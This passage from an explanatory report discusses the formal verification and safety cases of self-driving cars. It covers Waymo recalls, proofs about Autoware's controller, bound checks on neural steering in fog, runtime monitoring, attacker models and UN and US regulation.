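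Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. The company recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it was still working on a permanent fix in late November. Waymo said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they do not add to its count of injury crashes. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways anyway.

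Two of the properties described earlier would have been relevant here:

$$\Box\,\neg\,\text{in closed lane} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\,(\mathbf{B}\,\text{lane closed} \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{D}\,\text{enter}).$$

According to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, the June recall notice gave two causes. In some cases, the software failed to recognise the construction zone. Such a car violates the formula on the left but satisfies the one on the right, because it never believed that the lane was closed. In other cases, the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding a different hazard. If the car believed that the lane was closed, it violated both formulas. If the car's decisions came from a program of readable plans, a model checker could find such a wrong priority, as in Dennis's path-following robot.

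The attempt to pass the police cars would have tested the ranking of rules, because a police officer's directions have to come before everyday rules, as in the Highway Code. The car also has to recognise that the slow vehicles ahead are police cars controlling the traffic. Traffic agents that only follow lanes and keep their distance would never create this situation.

Waymo's second November recall, which concerned officers directing traffic at junctions, followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. The property to check is that a car stopped by an officer stays stopped until the officer waves it on, even if it loses sight of the officer. In the collision, the car may have dropped a belief too soon, whereas the danger in the platoon program was that a vehicle would keep one too long, such as the belief that an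 agreement still held after the leader had withdrawn it.

### Cars that stop and block the road

In December 2025, robotaxis reportedly stalled at junctions in San Francisco where the traffic lights had gone dark. What failed was a liveness property,

$$\Box\,(\text{at junction} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{clear of junction}),$$

where $\Diamond$ means "at some later moment". Even this is too weak for city traffic, because a car that cleared the junction after two hours would satisfy it. A useful version needs a time limit, and so a timed model.

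Waymo's crash comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its own car. If a Waymo car stalls and two other drivers collide while steering around it, the crash isn't counted. Waymo does this to match the police records, which work the same way for human drivers. This makes the comparison fair, but it misses some of the harm a badly placed vehicle can do. It also doesn't measure delays to buses or fire engines.

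Testing one car can't reveal problems that arise in a fleet. When traffic lights lose power, human drivers decide separately and most eventually go, but cars with the same software may all hesitate in the same way. Waymo's cars can ask a remote human assistant for information in unusual situations, and a widespread power cut could cause many cars to send requests at once, faster than the assistants can answer them. To predict this, a model would have to include many copies of the ego vehicle and the assistants they share.

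California now sets time limits for dealing with blockages. Under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also tell a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. An engineer could check both limits with timed automata, but a car stalled waiting for help may not be able to leave when told to.

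### Causes, deaths, new software and new cities

Crash rates also provide little evidence about causes. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. The other driver may have been careless in most of them. Auto Service World reports that, in the IIHS study, the Waymo car struck the other vehicle in only about 14% of the more serious crashes. But a car that brakes unexpectedly would produce the same pattern. An investigator would need the logs of each crash, like those that Fremont and colleagues replayed, to distinguish between these explanations.

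Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its fatal crashes with those of human drivers, so it combines them with serious-injury crashes. It has had only about 3 crashes in this combined category, where human drivers would have had about 58. For deaths alone, the company cites a simulation that put its software into reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Road data can't yet confirm this result, although a check on the simulation would be most valuable for fatal crashes.

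The 271 million miles also combine many versions of the software. At Waymo's average rate, a new version that had driven 5 million miles would have had three or four injury crashes. If it were twice as dangerous, it would have had six or seven, but a version no worse than average would also have six or more about one time in eight. The early record of an update can therefore show a severe decline in safety but not a moderate one.

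Road records can sometimes show that a repair has failed. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations happened after the company said it had installed the update.

Results from one city are also a poor guide to another. In Waymo's comparison, the human injury-crash rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so the same crash record would look much better in San Francisco. None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Conditions can change even on those roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded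 stretch of a 40 mph road that it could not cross on April 20, 2026. The incident led to another recall.

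## What a safety case needs beyond verified behaviour

A safety case must also cover hazards such as flooded roads, worn brakes and overloaded computers, which can make a car fail even if it deals correctly with every other road user. For example, for the claim "the vehicle yields to a pedestrian at a crossing", a proof about the driving program can establish that the program orders a stop whenever it believes someone is crossing. Whether the car stops in time also depends on several other parts of the car.

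### From the camera to the brakes

| Step | What a behavioural proof assumes | Other evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The car detects the pedestrian early enough and in the right place | Detection rates on labelled recordings, separated by light, weather and type of pedestrian |
| Prediction | The pedestrian's real movement is one that the model allows | Recorded crossings, including how often people exceed the assumed speed |
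| Decision | The program in the car is the one that engineers verified | Program model checking and a record of software versions |
| Control code | The car follows the path that the decision program chose | Proofs about motion, and checks that the code matches them |
| Computing hardware | Each calculation finishes on time and without corruption | Worst-case timing analysis and tests with deliberate faults |
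| Brakes | The car slows at the assumed rate | Track tests on wet and dry roads, and maintenance records |
| Remote support | Late, wrong or missing advice does not make the car drive on | Measured delays, and tests with the connection cut |

The steps from detecting a pedestrian to stopping the car share a limited amount of time, so a delay in one leaves less for the others. At 30 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its camera detects the pedestrian 0.3 seconds late, the car has 4 metres less in which to stop.

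The vehicle's components also share a single limit on failures. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for fewer than one accident per million hours, which engineers have to turn into reliability targets for the sensors, actuators and control system. Suppose the target is one failure to yield per million crossings. If the camera misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 and the car fails to stop each time, it fails ten times as often as the target allows, even if its decision-making has been proved correct.

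The platoon proof treated the agent's computation as instantaneous, but in a real car the driving program shares processors with camera software that needs a lot of computing power. In *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024) propose verifying how engineers assign programs to processor cores and whether back-up copies take over correctly after a fault, but they have not yet done this for a vehicle.

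Remote support includes remote assistance, where a person supplies information while the software drives, and remote driving, where the person drives. A British paper of October 2026, listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, makes this distinction. A proof about the program can cover remote assistance if it allows for bad advice, but it does not cover remote driving.

### Autoware's controller

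A planner usually outputs a trajectory, a list of points with a position, heading and speed for each. The controller has to make the car follow it. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines this step in Autoware, which crashed often in the Michigan tests.

The controller recalculates steering and acceleration about every 0.03 seconds. Its formulas are too complicated for the theorem prover KeYmaera X to handle easily, so Ishii adapted a simpler model of a ground robot. The model describes the target point as seen from the car, $x$ metres ahead and $y$ metres to the left:

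$$x' = v(ky - 1), \qquad y' = -vkx, \qquad v' = a.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ its acceleration and $k$ the curvature of its path, and a prime marks a rate of change. On a straight path $k$ is zero, and the target approaches at speed $v$. The model allows any $k$ and $a$ for which the target lies within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the arc the car is following and enough distance remains to reach the target speed.

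Ishii proved that a car meeting these conditions stays within the margin, and has the right speed whenever it comes within $\varepsilon$ of the target. The liveness result is weaker because it shows that some sequence of accelerations would bring the car to the target, but not that Autoware would choose it.

The safety proof applies to Autoware only while Autoware's choices meet the conditions. To find out how often they do, Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. A script divided the recordings into short stretches, each ending at a target point, and checked the conditions at every step. The table gives the results for a margin of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

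| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM, which uses a physics engine |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The car reached its target in every stretch that met the conditions, at every margin Ishii tried. The simple simulator produced more than 2,000 such stretches, so the conditions seem to be a reliable sign that the car will arrive, although the stretches overlap and are not independent. However, the proof leaves out about one stretch in six in the simple simulator and more than one in five in AWSIM.

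Another 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no recording because planning or control failed. Ishii excluded them, which is reasonable in a study of the monitoring method, but a safety case would need an explanation for these failures.

Autoware reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s, so to support the pedestrian claim, a planner should aim to stop the car well short of the crossing. The study did not cover collision avoidance and tested only one of Autoware's two steering controllers. The script also took the car's position from the controller, so it could not detect any error in that position.

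### Steering in fog that nobody drove through

In some cars, one neural network turns camera images directly into steering, with no separate planner. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried to prove how such networks behave in conditions that fall between those covered by test drives. They trained four small networks in the simulator CARLA, two for a highway and two for an urban main road. On each road, one network trained only in clear conditions and the other also in fog, at night and in low sun. The simulated car drove at a constant 20 mph, with 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane.

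At many points along each road, they captured one clear image and one foggy image from the same camera position, then defined every blend of the two:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{fog}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Bound propagation passes the whole range of $s$ through the network's layers and returns an interval that contains every steering output the blends could produce. This interval may be too wide, so the range of $s$ was divided into 16 pieces to narrow it.

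One odd image hardly changes a car's path, so the change in steering was averaged along the road and compared with the constant steering error, about 0.84 degrees, that would use up the spare 67 centimetres in 1.85 seconds. The figure of 1.85 seconds had been fitted to earlier laps on the highway.

On the highway, all six informative verdicts matched what the car did in simulated laps, as did four of six on the main road. Both exceptions involved one network, which drove safely in fog and at night but failed the formal check. It exceeded the limit only if the strength of the fog or darkness varied from place to place in the worst possible pattern, which is much harsher than ordinary patchy fog.

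Full fog changed the average steering of the network trained only in clear conditions on the main road by 0.69 of the limit, and full low sun changed it by 0.37, so the network would have passed a check of those images alone. At intermediate strengths, the change reached 1.01 times the limit in fog and 1.87 times in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues interpret these as failures between the test cases.

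The driving results make that interpretation doubtful. The car left its lane on every lap at full strength, so an ordinary driving test also found the problem, and nobody drove the car at intermediate strengths. The full-strength laps also show a weakness in the criterion, because the car left its lane even though the average change was within the limit. Errors to the left and right can cancel in an average even when they don't cancel on the road. A drifting car also receives images that the calculation did not include.

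The bound on the network's output is proved, but concluding from it that "the car stays in its lane" relies on a rule of thumb. The method is still useful for searching a large range of conditions, since each result took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. Applying it to the pedestrian claim would require a similar rule for braking. Rain would need a different approach, because CARLA's rain is partly random and two images cannot represent it.

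### Checking assumptions while the car drives

Runtime monitoring checks during a drive whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Ishii's script could do this because it needs little computing power, but so far it has only checked recordings.

Suppose a proof about the crossing depends on the car being able to brake at 6 m/s², but the monitor now measures a maximum of only 4.5 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance from 30 mph has grown from 15 metres to 20. Slowing to 26 mph brings it back to 15 metres.

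That response has to come from another part of the software, and engineers have to design and verify it separately. Leahy and colleagues point out that a monitor can detect weak braking but cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. Stopping is not always safe, as the robotaxis that stalled at dark junctions showed. UN experts are still discussing what a car must do after it has stopped because of a fault, according to a September 2026 paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs.

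Monitors can also detect a problem too late. Weak brakes may go undetected until the car first brakes hard, which could be at the crossing. A monitor also needs a source of information separate from the driving program's, or it will share that program's errors. The cruise-control agent's monitor could have this problem.

Leahy and colleagues also distinguish between a car that has left the conditions it was designed for and a model that described those conditions badly. A car that has left those conditions can return to them, and the proof will apply again. If the model was wrong, the proof may never have applied, and engineers have to correct the model.

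### Attackers

Ordinary traffic models include careless drivers but not attackers who want the car to fail. An attacker might forge messages between vehicles, feed false readings to sensors or obstruct the car, and each kind of attack affects different proofs.

In the platoon, if an agreement were forged, the AJPF result about the car's beliefs would still hold, but the Uppaal result about the gap would not. To check this case, an engineer can replace the communication link in the model with an attacking agent. The usual attacker, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao introduced in the early 1980s, can read, block, repeat and invent messages but cannot break the encryption.

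Digital signatures would stop this agent from inventing an agreement, but it could still resend an old one unless each message carries a time or a serial number. Signatures also fail if someone takes over the leader's software, so the joining car should use its own sensors to confirm the gap.

False sensor readings undermine any proof that relies on measured distances. A proof that allows for every error up to half a metre also covers an attacker who picks the worst error in that range, but not one who can cause larger errors. One solution is to limit how many sensors the attacker controls. If three sensors measure the distance to a pedestrian and one is false, the middle reading lies within the range of the two correct ones. This fails if one bright light can dazzle all three sensors.

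Estimated failure rates are even more vulnerable, because an attacker can choose the situation. The car in the earlier cut-in example failed in 5 of every million encounters, but someone who cut in on purpose would cause a failure one time in 20, and more often after learning which manoeuvres work.

Obstructing a driverless car takes no technical skill. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. At a crossing, someone who knows that the car always yields could step out every time it starts to move. The safety property still holds, but the car may never get through. The liveness proof doesn't rule this out, because it has to assume that people eventually stop stepping out.

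An engineer can model this person as an agent whose goal is to keep the car waiting, and then check

$$\langle\langle \text{ego} \rangle\rangle\, \Diamond\, \text{clear of crossing},$$

which means that the ego vehicle has a strategy for getting through whatever the other agents do. MCMAS, the tool that checked the car-park agent's rules, can handle formulas like this. If the only way forward is over the crossing, no safe strategy exists, and the designers have to provide another option, such as turning round or calling for help.

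Test agents that try to cause crashes, like the attacking cars in Teach-to-Crash, already do part of the security testing. A security test also has to specify what the attacker can control, since an attacker with no limits could invalidate any proof.

### Making proofs and tests support each other

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022; V&V means verification and validation) describes how different kinds of evidence could compensate for each other's weaknesses. It suggests testing at the edges of a proof's assumptions. For example, simulating pedestrians at 1.9, 2.1 and 3 m/s would show whether the BMW becomes dangerous as soon as pedestrians exceed the assumed limit of 2 m/s or has some margin. Proofs usually cover one rule at a time, but simulation can check several at once, such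 as whether a car turning left signals, stays behind a cyclist and yields to the pedestrian.

The team would like to use "corroborate" in the philosopher Karl Popper's strict sense, in which a claim gains support when someone tries to refute it and fails. By that standard, a test that merely agrees with a proof adds little. For example, if the simulator and the proof both limit pedestrians to 2 m/s, the test provides no evidence about faster ones. The paper is a plan and reports no experiments.

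A safety case also needs evidence that the simulator is accurate enough for the claims it supports. *Simulation Verification & Validation*, a 2022 British report by Zhang, separates checks on moving objects from checks on scenery. Recorded paths may be enough to validate simulated traffic, while a simulated camera needs realistic images. The report also compares laser scans of a real place with its digital copy. A simulator with accurate braking but crude images could therefore support a claim about braking but not one about detecting pedestrians.

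Combining evidence is harder when suppliers do not disclose how their components work. Burgio and colleagues recommend giving each component a contract. A camera supplier might guarantee to report every pedestrian within 40 metres in 0.2 seconds, provided the lens is clean and it is daytime. The carmaker can then prove, without seeing the supplier's code, that the car brakes early enough.

That proof depends on the supplier's guarantee being true, so Burgio and colleagues would also monitor the component while the car drives. Standard monitors are designed for definite inputs, but a camera system may classify an object as a pedestrian with 80% confidence.

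There is also no settled way to calculate the accuracy of a whole chain of components. If two components are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right about 98% of the time. But their errors may not be independent, because the same fog might affect both.

### What approval bodies ask for

As of early December 2026, none of the main published standards or rules requires multi-agent verification, but those that call for a safety case allow such verification as evidence.

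UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the whole system, including maintenance and computing hardware. It sets no pass mark for driving and does not prescribe a method of proof.

UN Regulation 157, for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, is more specific. As first adopted in 2020, it requires the car to avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision is longer than

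$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in m/s. This is enough time for a car that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At a difference of 10 m/s, it means a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle holds its speed throughout, so the test needs no reacting agents. A UN working party adopted further amendments in September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs describes as covering safety management and use in several territories.

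The new UN rules for fully automated driving consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also suits countries that do not. According to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, both rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after approval than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and that authorities can question whether a simulation is credible. One requirement, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", is close to the aim of RSS.

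The vehicle must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that allows manufacturers to show this by different methods and does not presume any one is better. A multi-agent proof or simulation could be one such method, if the manufacturer can justify its model of the other road users.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026) gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs reports that experts are due to discuss the safety-case provisions and end-to-end neural networks in The Hague from December 7 to 11.

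The United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not copy the UN text into its regulations. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, is updating its voluntary guidance instead. GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases, remote assistance and advanced testing methods among the possible chapters, and public comments are open until July 31, 2027. Binding rules may follow. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

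Great Britain's safety principles are still in draft, so a manufacturer can't yet know how much weight a British assessor would give to a multi-agent proof.
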